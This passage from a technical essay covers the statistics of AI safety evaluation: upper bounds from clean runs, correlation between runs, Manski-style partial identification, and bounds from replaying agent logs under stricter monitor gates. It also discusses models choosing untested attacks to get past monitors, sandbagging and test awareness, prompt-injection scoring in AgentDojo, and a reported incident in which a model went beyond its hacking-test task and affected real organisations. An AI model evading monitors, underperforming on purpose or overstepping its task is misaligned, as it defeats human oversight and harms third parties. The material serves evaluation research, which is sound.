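| Correlation ρ | Effective runs | Bound using the design effect | Bound using the beta-binomial model |
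|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The heuristic happens to be the more cautious method here, but the beta-binomial model assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution across tasks. Suppose instead that the AI model can do about a tenth of all tasks, succeeds at those roughly half the time, and has no chance at the rest. The correlation is still 0.5, but the bound is about 5.0%, not 3.4%. The bound also depends on how success rates vary between tasks, which the correlation doesn't fully determine.

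The correction is necessary in a safety case because the 30 tasks are used as a sample of everything users might try. If the developer cares only about the average success rate on these exact tasks, the 1% bound is valid without the correction, however much the tasks differ.

Measured correlations are often high. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 2,400 responses to 120 prompts had a correlation of 0.26 and were equivalent to 407 independent responses. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Their correlation of about 0.9 reduced the effective sample to about 130 and widened the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), language models judged the same item ten times, and the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81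 independent ones. None of these studies tested a dangerous capability, so their figures may not apply to tests that do. But even the lowest correlation, 0.26, would raise the bound in the running example above 2% under both methods.

A developer who sees no failures in 300 tests cannot estimate ρ from them, because the outcomes do not vary. Official statisticians have the same problem. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) note in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* that the effective sample size is undefined when nobody in a survey has the condition of interest. Their rules then use the actual sample size and require a statistician to review the estimate. For other counts, the agency puts the effective sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which is generally conservative according to CDC's *Statistical reliability of estimates*. Kaur advises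 against using an effective sample size in this formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Bowyer and colleagues give a further reason to prefer the beta-binomial model. Of the methods they tried on simulated clusters of questions, only a Bayesian version of this model had the right error rate at every sample size.

The developer could estimate ρ from easier tasks that the model sometimes completes, but would have to argue that the harder tasks behave the same way. Counting tasks instead of runs is safer. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out that a perfectly correlated cluster is a single observation. Thirty tasks with no completions give an upper bound of 9.5%, which holds for any pattern of correlation within tasks, provided the tasks are an independent sample. For the same reason, 149 different tasks with one run each would support the 2% claim better than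 300 runs spread over 30 tasks.

### Choosing what to count

Kaur gives a real case in which the choice of unit matters. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four of 328 test prompts. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the rate per prompt runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, and users receive individual responses. The card does not give the number of bad responses, so Kaur concludes that nobody can recover the rate per response. Still, if each of the four prompts produced between one and five bad responses, the observed rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.22%.

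The gap between the two units can be large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, 0.3% to 16.6% of requests produced a harmful answer, depending on the model. After 10,000 samples per request, 17.9% to 99.5% had produced at least one. Two models that tied at 1.6% on the first measure reached 74% and 64% on the second. A developer worried about an attacker who can ask the same question thousands of times needs the second measure.

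Red-team attacks are harder to count because each one may depend on the results of earlier ones. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert as a single trial if the expert chose each prompt in light of the last reply. The developer has to start again with a different person or a fresh random seed to get a second independent trial. If the 200 attacks in the control example came from four people who each refined 50 attacks, the 5.8% bound is too low.

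### How much a clean result proves

An upper bound says which rates are hard to reconcile with a clean result. Kaur measures the strength of the evidence with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result is under two hypotheses. One is that the harm rate is an unacceptable p, and the other is that it is a lower rate rp, where r is usually one half. For n clean trials,

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ

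A ratio near 1 means that the result hardly distinguishes the hypotheses. A given number of clean runs shows less when the harm is rarer. In the running example, 300 clean runs are 21 times as likely at a success rate of 1% as at 2%, but only 1.35 times as likely at 0.1% as at 0.2%.

The next table gives the number of clean, independent trials that Kaur calculates for various standards of evidence. "False certification" means that a model with the stated harm rate produces a clean result by luck.

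| Standard | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result is twice as likely at half the rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Clean result is ten times as likely at half the rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Clean result is 100 times as likely at half the rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

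Each tenfold fall in the harm rate requires about ten times as many trials, so any limit on the number of trials sets a boundary. If N is the largest feasible number and t is the likelihood ratio that the assessor requires (which Kaur derives from the costs of the two possible mistakes), the boundary rate is approximately

p = −ln t / [N(1 − r)]

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and t = 0.5, this is 0.0014%, or one in 72,000. For any rate below that, even the largest feasible test cannot double the odds that the true rate is half the given rate rather than the given rate itself. Kaur concludes that developers should then rely on other evidence rather than ask for larger benchmarks.

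That conclusion depends on the harm rate the developer needs to rule out, which is set by what society can tolerate. After 100,000 trials without harm, the upper bound is 0.003%, even if the true rate is far lower. The test is large enough if a rate of 0.01% is tolerable. The bound becomes an obstacle when the tolerable rate is very low, as it would be for help with a weapon capable of mass casualties.

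Kaur also compares a clean result with a single observed failure. For 520 prompts, the clean result is stronger evidence when the harm rate in question is above about 0.13%, and the single failure is stronger below that. At a rate of 1%, Kaur reports that the clean result has 1.4 times the weight. But both results favour safety at that rate, because a model with a 1% harm rate would be expected to fail about five times in 520 prompts. One failure still proves that the model can produce the harm, whereas no number of clean trials can rule that out.

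### Audits of benchmarks and company reports

Kaur used these formulas to audit eight public evaluation suites with between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to bound the harm rate at 1%, but none has the 2,995 needed to bound it at 0.1%. A clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench.

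The suites are worse at detecting improvement. If the old model had a harm rate of 1% and the new one has a rate of 0.5%, a suite would detect the drop 15% to 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

This audit covers the size of the test suites but not their quality. Kaur assumed the harm rates and says that published estimates for leading models are sparse. Two of the suites do not measure harmful responses. The 250 items counted from one are safe requests that a model should answer, and the other is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. Arithmetic gives the required numbers of trials, but which column of the table applies to a given danger is an open question.

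A second audit, by Kaur, covered nine reports on AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result in these reports gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Without both numbers, an outside reader cannot calculate even the simplest bound in this section. None of the reports described how strongly the trials were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and the newest report in it dates from May 2025, so it does not describe current practice.

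### Ways to need fewer trials

Kaur's boundary holds for a fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule counts more outputs as harmful, which raises the measured rate and makes that rate easier to study. In the running example, the testers could count every run in which the model gets past a network's first defence, even if it goes no further. They would then need to know how often the model succeeds after getting that far.

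Better elicitation also helps. In an invented example of Kaur's, a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A failed campaign is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable than if it is unsafe, and a benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to give the same evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely for an acceptable model, so a high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make a red team informative. Estimating these rates requires models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, including positive controls.

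According to Kaur, the boundary would move if someone found a way to search for rare harms that needs fewer than the usual 1/p trials, where p is the probability of harm on each trial. Importance sampling is a candidate. Testers alter the model so that it misbehaves more often, then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each such answer is 1,000 times less likely from the original, the original's harm rate is about 0.01%.

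Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around 0.01% from 500 samples. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrained the model's weights to make a chosen event more common. For the events whose true probabilities they could check best, which ranged from one in a billion to one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included.

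These results weaken the claim that testing cannot measure rare harms, but they do not yet provide the upper bound a safety case needs. Yang and colleagues worked with two small models and measured the chance of an event for one fixed input at a time. With 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for the rarest events averaged a factor of about 16. The method also produces an estimate rather than an upper bound, and if some way of causing the harm never appears in the altered model's outputs, the estimate will be too low with no visible sign of a problem.

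Nazeri and colleagues provide a lower bound instead of an upper one, and it has no sampling error. They search for harmful responses and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the classifier labels these responses correctly, the true harm rate must be at least that sum. This bound can show that a model is too dangerous to release, but not that it is safe enough.

### From test inputs to deployment

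All these methods concern the inputs that the testers chose. Without an assumption that links those inputs to deployment, a clean test result puts no upper limit on harm in deployment. Kaur shows that this holds even if the tests can include the dangerous inputs. Suppose that a model always causes harm on a certain kind of request, which makes up 0.1% of the test distribution and 90% of real use. If the testers run 300 tests, they have a 74% chance of seeing no harm and reporting an upper bound of 1%, while the harm rate in deployment is at least 90%.

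Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real requests. The real requests came from ordinary use, so this comparison does not settle how well the benchmarks represent attacks. But Angell and colleagues found that innocently rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so even small differences can matter.

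*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explicitly makes the linking assumption that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution, and forecasts risk when deployment involves far more requests than testing. The method estimates the probability of a bad response to each test request, then extrapolates from the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a larger set of requests. For misuse, forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all tests of this kind, the method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, so its forecasts are not upper bounds even when the assumption holds.

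A weaker assumption can be enough for a bound. Suppose the model responds to each input the same way in testing and deployment, and no kind of input is more than three times as common in deployment as in the tests. The deployment rate can then be at most three times the test rate. In the running example, if the runs are independent, the 1% bound on the test rate becomes a 3% bound on the deployment rate, which is above the 2% limit.

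## The range of risk the data allow

The threefold cap at the end of the last section was an assumption, and a reviewer could reject it. The economist Charles Manski's method starts without such an assumption. The analyst first works out which values of the target quantity are possible if the unobserved cases could have turned out in any way, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how far each narrows the range.

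### Runs that nobody could grade

The simplest case is missing outcomes. Suppose that testers cannot grade a share m of their runs, and that the model succeeds at a rate r in the runs they can grade. The success rate over all the runs is a weighted average:

true rate = r(1 − m) + u × m

where u is the success rate in the ungraded runs. The data contain no information about u, except that it must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives Manski's bounds:

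r(1 − m) ≤ true rate ≤ r(1 − m) + m

The width of the range is m, whatever the value of r.

In the running example, suppose 30 of the 300 runs crashed before the software could grade them, and the model failed the other 270. Then r is 0 and m is 10%, so the success rate in the sample is between 0% and 10%. The 1% bound in the last section assumed that every run was graded. If the testers count the 30 ungraded runs as successes, the 95% upper bound rises to about 13%. Even if only two runs were ungraded, counting them as successes would put the bound just over the tolerable 2%.

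Testers often drop ungraded runs from the calculation. This assumes that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that success is equally common in graded and ungraded runs. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski argues that this assumption is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. In a capability test, a model that gains control of the test machine may also crash it or break its logging, which would make success more common in the ungraded runs.

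Running more tests doesn't help if a tenth of them keep crashing. The testers would do better to recover the 30 transcripts and grade them by hand.

Manski's bounds are sharp, meaning every value between them is possible given the data and the assumptions. The 30 ungraded runs could contain any number of successes from 0 to 30, so narrowing the 0%–10% range would require new data or a new assumption. A range of 0%–20% would also contain the true rate, but it would not be sharp. Such a range, called an outer bound, is safe to use in a safety case but exaggerates how much is unknown.

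### Situations the tests leave out

The same algebra covers the gap between testing and deployment. Let c be the share of deployment situations that the tests represent, and r the success rate under test. Nobody has observed the remaining share, 1 − c, so

c × r ≤ deployment rate ≤ c × r + (1 − c)

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* gives this risk formula for an evaluator who knows how common the untested situations are but not how the model behaves in them.

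When the tolerable rate is low, the tests have to represent nearly all of real use. If the model never succeeds under test, the upper end of the range is 1 − c, so the tests have to represent at least 98% of real use to keep it within 2%. If the test rate could be as high as the 1% sampling bound, they have to represent about 99%.

Coverage is hard to establish because "represent" includes the linking assumption that the model succeeds as often in those deployment situations as in the matching tests. Requests that look alike can get different responses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense got around a model's safety training. A present-tense test set would seem to cover such requests but would miss the past-tense versions that get around the training. A model that behaves differently whenever it recognises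 a test is a more serious problem, because none of the tests would then represent deployment, c would be zero, and the range would run from 0% to 100%.

After release, a developer can estimate coverage by taking a random sample of real requests and checking how many are of a kind the tests included. Before release, they have to rely on judgement or on requests to an earlier model.

The coverage formula is harder to defend in control evaluations than in evaluations of ordinary use, because ordinary users do not choose their requests to avoid the test set. In the earlier example, six of 200 attacks (3%) got past the monitor. If the red team tried the kinds of attack that make up 90% of those the deployed model would attempt, between 2.7% and 12.7% of the model's attacks would get through. But a model trying to cause harm chooses its own attacks. If it can guess what the red team tried, it may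 favour the kinds that nobody tested, and c could be far below 90%.

### What each assumption buys

The table shows how assumptions about the untested attacks narrow the range in the control example, where c is 90% and r is 3%. It leaves out sampling error, which would widen every range.

| Assumption about the untested kinds of attack | Their success rate | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 2.7% to 12.7% |
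| At most half succeed | 0% to 50% | 2.7% to 7.7% |
| They succeed at most 5 points more often than tested attacks | 0% to 8% | 2.7% to 3.5% |
| They succeed no more often than tested attacks | 0% to 3% | 2.7% to 3.0% |
| They succeed exactly as often as tested attacks | 3% | 3.0% |

The assumption in the fourth row is a form of monotonicity, which fixes the direction of a difference but not its size. The one in the third row caps the size. In general, if the untested rate exceeds the tested rate by at most δ, the upper end of the range is

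r + (1 − c) × δ

Another possible assumption is that outcomes change smoothly, so that similar cases have similar results. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses this to narrow Manski's bounds.

Narrowing the range requires stronger assumptions, which make the conclusions less credible. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Each assumption in the table implies the one above it, so it cannot be more likely to be true than that one. The law does not rank two assumptions when neither implies the other. It also does not measure how credible any assumption is, and Manski concedes that credibility may resist definition.

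A developer could misuse the table by starting from the tolerable rate and picking whichever assumption brings the range below it. Manski calls this conflating science and advocacy. One safeguard is to publish the whole table, so that reviewers can see which assumption the conclusion depends on and use the range from the last row whose assumption they accept.

Assumptions that give a single number often contradict one another. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe three that policy researchers use to fill in an outcome nobody has observed. All three have counterparts in AI. Suppose that a developer's current model breaks a safety rule in 1% of tests and 2% of real use, and that a new model breaks it in 3% of tests. The developer wants to know the new model's rate in real use, and could assume any of the following:

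- Real use stays as it was with the current model, which gives 2%.
- The new model behaves the same in real use as under test, which gives 3%.
- The rate rises by the same amount in both settings, which gives 4%.

At most one of these assumptions can be right. Manski and the economist John Pepper faced the same choice when studying how gun laws affect crime, and they replaced assumptions that two quantities are equal with limits on how much they differ. If each of the three assumptions here is wrong by at most two points, the ranges are 0% to 4%, 1% to 5% and 2% to 6%. Only values from 2% to 4% fall within all three ranges.

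The data can also show that a cap is too tight. If the developer allows each assumption an error of only half a point, the three ranges have no value in common, so at least one cap must be wrong. *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) uses the term "falsification point" for the smallest cap that leaves at least one possible value, which here is one point. The current model's rates in testing and real use also differ by one point, which gives the developer some evidence for choosing a cap.

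When several teams have studied the same thing, combining their ranges can produce a narrower one. In Manski's example, data from three clinicians put patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must lie between 50% and 60%. The two wider ranges set both of these limits. Evaluators with different gaps in their data could combine results this way, provided the model's true rate is the same in all their tests.

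Every range so far treats a value as either possible or impossible. Dominitz and Manski find this too rigid and propose giving each possibility a degree of membership between 0 and 1. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to one. An assessor who doubts a cap of five points but cannot dismiss it could then give larger differences a low degree instead of excluding them. The proposal is new, and they leave open whether decision makers will find it useful.

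### Confidence bounds on the ends of a range

The ends of a range are themselves estimates from a finite sample. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attacks and can grade 900 of them, of which 27 succeed. The estimated range is 2.7% to 12.7%, but another 1,000 attacks would give slightly different ends.

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, point out that a 95% interval can be designed to contain either the whole identified range or just the true value 95% of the time. An interval for just the true value can be narrower. If the range is wide, the true value can be close to only one of its ends, so only a sampling error at that end can make the interval miss it. The interval then needs to extend only 1.64 standard errors beyond each end instead of the usual 1.96. In the example, an interval for the true value runs from about 1.9% to 14.4%, and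 an interval for the whole range from about 1.7% to 14.8%.

This shortcut fails when the range is narrow. If the red team can grade almost every attack, the true value is close to both ends at once, the interval can miss on either side, and its real coverage falls towards 90%. The interval would even be shorter with a few missing outcomes than with none. Imbens and Manski therefore let the multiplier C depend on the width of the range:

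Φ(C + √N × Δ/σ) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, N the sample size, Δ the estimated width, and σ the larger of the standard deviations for the two ends. C is 1.96 when the width is zero and falls to 1.64 as the range becomes wide compared with the sampling error.

Stoye's *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* (2007) found that Imbens and Manski's proof depends on a condition they had not noticed. The condition is that the estimate of the width has to be unusually precise when the true width is close to zero. Missing outcomes satisfy this condition but some other applications don't, and Stoye gives an interval for those.

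A safety case usually needs only an upper limit, in which case neither complication matters. A one-sided 95% upper bound on the top of the range is also a valid bound on the true rate, however wide the range is. When successes are rare, the developer can count every ungraded run as a success and apply the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives the 13% figure above.

The same approach can apply to a rule that nobody has tried. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) estimates how well reviewers would match papers if a conference assigned them differently. When a pairing has no recorded outcome, the analysis fills in the lowest possible score and then the highest, and puts an Imbens–Manski interval around the two results.

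### Replaying an agent's logs

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies Manski's bounds to AI agents already in use. It examines how much an organisation that wants to tighten a safeguard or install a new model can establish about the new system's risk from logs of the current system's behaviour.

In Zhao and colleagues' setup, an agent carries out a task by calling software tools. A monitor scores each proposed call for risk, and a gate acts on the score. The gate let every call through while they recorded the logs. They then considered two kinds of stricter gate. A stopping gate ends the episode (one recorded attempt at a task) at the first call that scores above a threshold. A retry gate refuses the call and lets the agent try something else.

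Zhao and colleagues replay an episode by applying the new rule to the recorded scores and looking for the first step where it would have acted differently. Each episode then falls into one of three cases.

| What happens under the new rule | Where the outcome comes from |
|---|---|
| The gate takes the same action at every step | The log |
| The gate stops the episode | The log up to that step, plus a declared value for what follows |
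| The gate refuses a call and the agent continues | A similar logged case, a new run, or worst-case bounds |

The harm rate under the new rule is the sum of the contributions from the three cases. For the continuing episodes, the worst-case lower bound assumes that no further harm follows the refusal, and the upper bound assumes that harm follows whenever it can. These episodes correspond to the ungraded runs in Manski's formula.

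Zhao and colleagues illustrate the cases with an invented episode of four steps, which the monitor scores at 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. A gate with a threshold of 0.94 lets the first two calls through and acts on the third. If it stops the episode, any harm in the first two steps still counts, but the fourth step never happens, so neither does any harm it would have caused. If it refuses the call and the agent tries again, nobody can tell from the log what the agent would do next, because none of its calls were refused during logging.

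The method assumes that nothing else about the system changes and that the agent does not anticipate the new gate. The second assumption can fail. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about a stopping gate, the gate ended 181 of 400 episodes, compared with 153 of 400 when the agent did not know about it.

#### Two retry gates

In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 episodes of an agent working through a command line in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. An episode counted as harmful if the agent broke a declared policy, for example by deleting files outside its workspace. They evaluated two retry gates under an approval rule fixed in advance. A gate passed if the upper 95% bound on the rate of harmful episodes was at most 25% and the lower 95% bound on the task success rate was at least 37%.

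| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate refuses a call | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rate from the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate after rerunning the refused episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision after the reruns and in live runs | Reject | Approve |

Zhao and colleagues could not decide on either gate from the log alone, because both ranges include 25%. Both ends of each range are attainable. An agent that gives up after a refusal produces the lower end, and one that breaks the policy whenever it gets another chance produces the upper end. The range for gate 2 is 35 points wide rather than 41 because in roughly 330 of the refused episodes the agent had already broken the policy, and in 69 others it had done no harm and had no steps left.

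Zhao and colleagues had saved a copy of the sandbox before every step with a high risk score, so they could restart each refused episode from the refusal and run only the rest. This took 1,032 reruns for gate 1 and 2,929 for gate 2. They fixed their predictions before looking at the live results. Both predictions fell within the 1.5-percentage-point margin they had set beforehand, and both decisions matched those from the live runs.

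The reruns used about half as many agent calls as a live test just large enough to reach both decisions 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues calculated the size of that live test afterwards. The reruns use fewer calls only if the log already exists. An organisation that had to create the log first would make more than twice as many calls as the live test.

Treating a refusal as the end of the episode would have led to the wrong decision. It puts gate 1's harm rate at 24.4%, the lower end of its range, and an assessor who relied on that figure would have approved a gate whose harm rate in the live runs was too high for approval. An assessor also can't use a fixed point within such ranges as a best guess, because the live rate falls at different points in different ranges. It was about 43% of the way up the range for gate 1 and 19% for gate 2. In a separate experiment with a weaker agent, the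 range calculated from the log was 2.3% to 42.2%, and the live rate was almost at the bottom, at 3.0%.

In all four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues made, the live harm rate was higher than the rerun rate, by between 0.1 and 0.8 points. For both gates in the table, the 90% interval for the difference excludes zero. The differences are small, but they matter for a safety case because they mean the reruns understated the risk.

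Zhao and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. If the probability of any outcome differs by at most γ between restarted and live episodes, the error in the overall harm rate is at most γ times the share of episodes that continue. For gate 2, about 40% of episodes continue and the estimated harm rate is nine points below the limit, so γ would have to exceed roughly 20 points before the error could be as large as that gap. For a gate whose estimated harm rate is much closer to the limit, even a small γ could produce an error as large as the gap, and no number of reruns would then be enough to certify the gate.

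#### What the log has to record

A log can show whether each episode would still have been harmful under a new stopping gate, but only if it records when harm occurred. If it records only that an episode was harmful at some point, and the new gate would have stopped that episode halfway, nobody can tell whether the harm came before the stop, and so still counts, or after it.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much the upper bound on harm rises when a log omits the time of harm. With the times recorded in a log of 300 episodes, they could certify that harm under a stopping gate would be at most 6.4%. Without them, the lowest bound they could certify was 15.9%, about 2.5 times as high. The bound rose from 5.1% to 11.1% in a second log of 1,000 episodes, and from 25.3% to 35.3% in a log from a stronger agent. Collecting more episodes without the time of harm would not remove the ambiguity. In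 an airline booking simulation, they recovered the times by rerunning their harm checker on the recorded calls, so an organisation that keeps enough detail may be able to fill in a missing field later.

The declared value for a stopped episode is another weak point, because the log cannot confirm it. Zhao and colleagues assumed that no harm follows a stop. In the log of 1,000 episodes, the gate would stop 372 before any harm occurred, so if a share p of those led to harm later, the overall rate would be

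3.9% + 37.2% × p

The rate would stay below 10% only if p were less than 16%. A user could plausibly cause this kind of harm by finishing the blocked task by hand or restarting the agent.

Gaps in the records are common in AI evaluation. In *What Does an Evaluation License?*, Qin and Tong (2026) tried to reconstruct published claims from 124 evaluations in Inspect Evals, a public collection that the UK's AI Security Institute helped to create. For 110 of them, the necessary evidence was not available in a usable form. Often the code to rerun the test was available, but the original results or the judge's decisions were missing. A rerun could not replace them because it would produce new data.

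Even with complete records, a result can depend on how the evaluator interprets them. Qin and Tong examined AgentDojo, a test of whether planted instructions can hijack an AI agent. Under the published scoring, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% against GPT-4o mini. Under another documented scoring of the same attacks, the figures were 32.0% and 19.7%, which reverses the order. Claude 3.5 had the lowest rate under both. Qin and Tong collect the results from every admissible interpretation into an identified set, and adding an interpretation can enlarge that set but never shrink it. They do not merge the percentages into one range, because the interpretations measure different quantities. Whoever writes a safety case would first have to specify which of these quantities it targets.

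#### How far replay reaches

Replay becomes less informative as tasks get longer. In a log of 600 episodes, Zhao and colleagues compared the first step with all 40 steps. The share of episodes in which a retry gate never intervened fell from 77% to 57%, and the range for its harm rate widened from 1.8%–3.0% to 4.3%–47.3%. The estimate for a stopping gate stayed at 4.3% from the fifteenth step onwards, apart from a few episodes with unknown outcomes.

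When Zhao and colleagues replayed the inputs from 99 logged episodes on a new model, it did not reproduce any of the episodes, so the old log was no evidence of the new model's risk. A developer who wants to apply evidence from one model to the next needs new runs or an explicit assumption about how much the two can differ.

The experiments used models of 14 and 27 billion parameters from one open-weight family, and none was trying to evade oversight. The bounds do not depend on this lack of evasion, because they already allow for an agent that does harm at every opportunity after a refusal. However, the reruns could be less accurate for an evasive agent, which might behave better than it would in live use if it noticed it was in a restored copy of an old episode.

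### Ranges that are too wide to use

The oldest objection to worst-case ranges is that they are too wide. The statistician William Cochran helped introduce them in the 1950s for surveys with missing answers, and later judged them too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly objects that the range for the difference between two treatments often includes zero, so it doesn't show which treatment is better. Uplift trials have this problem in a milder form. If 5% of each group drops out and nobody knows how those people would have done, the range for the difference between the groups is ten percentage points wide.

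The method's limited use also has practical causes. In *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, Maringgele (2025) blames a lack of software and of guidance on which of the many techniques to choose.

Manski replies that a wide range accurately describes what the data and the credible assumptions establish. Choosing a single number from that range adds no information. He also criticises researchers who avoid the problem by switching to a question they can answer precisely. An AI developer does this by reporting the exact success rate on 30 test tasks when the safety case needs the rate in deployment.

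A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. In the experiment, the log alone would have been enough to conclude that gate 2 met a tolerable harm rate of 50%, or to reject gate 1 if the tolerable rate had been 20%.

When a range does not settle the decision, the developer can trace its width to particular gaps in the evidence and compare the value of closing each one. Suppose that in the running example the testers could not grade 30 of the 300 runs, and the tests represent 95% of real use. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the deployment rate after various next steps, assuming the runs are independent and every run the testers can grade is a failure.

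| Next step | Upper bound on the deployment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Add 2,700 runs, a tenth of which again cannot be graded | 15% |
| Extend the tests to the other 5% of real use | 13% |
| Grade the 30 runs by hand | 6% |
| Grade the 30 runs by hand and extend the tests | 1% |

Reading 30 transcripts lowers the bound four times as much as running 2,700 more tests. A developer who looked only at the 1% sampling bound would have no reason to do either. The table also shows that neither grading nor wider coverage alone is enough to meet the 2% limit.

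This reply works only for gaps that somebody can close. Zhao and colleagues could rerun the refused episodes because they had saved copies of the sandbox. But no developer can run a test that the model is certain to mistake for real use, so part of the range may remain however much evidence the developer collects. The developer then has to defend a linking assumption or base the decision on the whole range.

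## When the model may hide ability or behave differently under test

A model that breaks into a test network has the ability to do so, but a model that fails may also have it if the testers didn't draw it out. A capability test by itself therefore gives a lower bound on what a model can do, while an inability argument needs an upper bound. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that more thorough testing cannot remove this asymmetry, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's full ability.

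Confidence bounds don't rule out hidden ability. In the running example, 300 clean runs put the model's success rate below 1% with the testers' prompts and tools. That 1% is an upper bound on the model's test performance, which is only a lower bound on its ability.

### Ability that testers fail to draw out

Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024. On a benchmark of software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. Another team then gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. The difference can be written as

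deployment rate = test rate + g

where g is the elicitation gap, meaning how much more often the model succeeds for its users than it did for the testers. If users had had the better tools, g would have been 66 percentage points on the first attempt.

The gap can grow after release, as users build better tools or train the model further. Models can also learn from material in a prompt, so a model that narrowly fails each part of a dangerous task might succeed once a user supplies the missing knowledge. A claim that a model lacks an ability therefore holds only for a limited time, and the developer has to repeat the tests as tools improve or include an allowance for improvement from the start.

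### Results that do not carry over to the next model

An upper bound on one model may be weak evidence about its successor. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests on a simulated company network with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

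If the runs are independent, 11 successes out of 11 give a 95% lower bound of 76% on GPT-6 Astra's success rate on this network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had failed 12 times out of 12, its 95% upper bound would have been 22%. Both bounds can be correct because they apply to different models, but a developer who applied the 22% bound to GPT-6 Astra would have been badly wrong. Limits on attackers' budgets can go out of date just as quickly. The median cost of a successful run was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

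The successful tests prove an ability only under the conditions tested. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Applying even the lower bound from these tests to a real, defended company requires a linking assumption.

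Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports another test, in which the model made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not contradict AISI's result, because the targets were different. It shows why a model's failure against one set of well-defended targets is a poor upper bound on what it can do against others.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. One remedy is to train the model on correct solutions until it shows whatever skill it has. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply examples, such as known software flaws. This training cannot reveal a skill that no human has, because nobody can write the examples.

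Sandbagging usually depends on evaluation awareness, which can also change a model's conduct. A model might follow rules because it suspects that someone is checking. AISI had a chance to study this after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a hacking test in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people or organisations.

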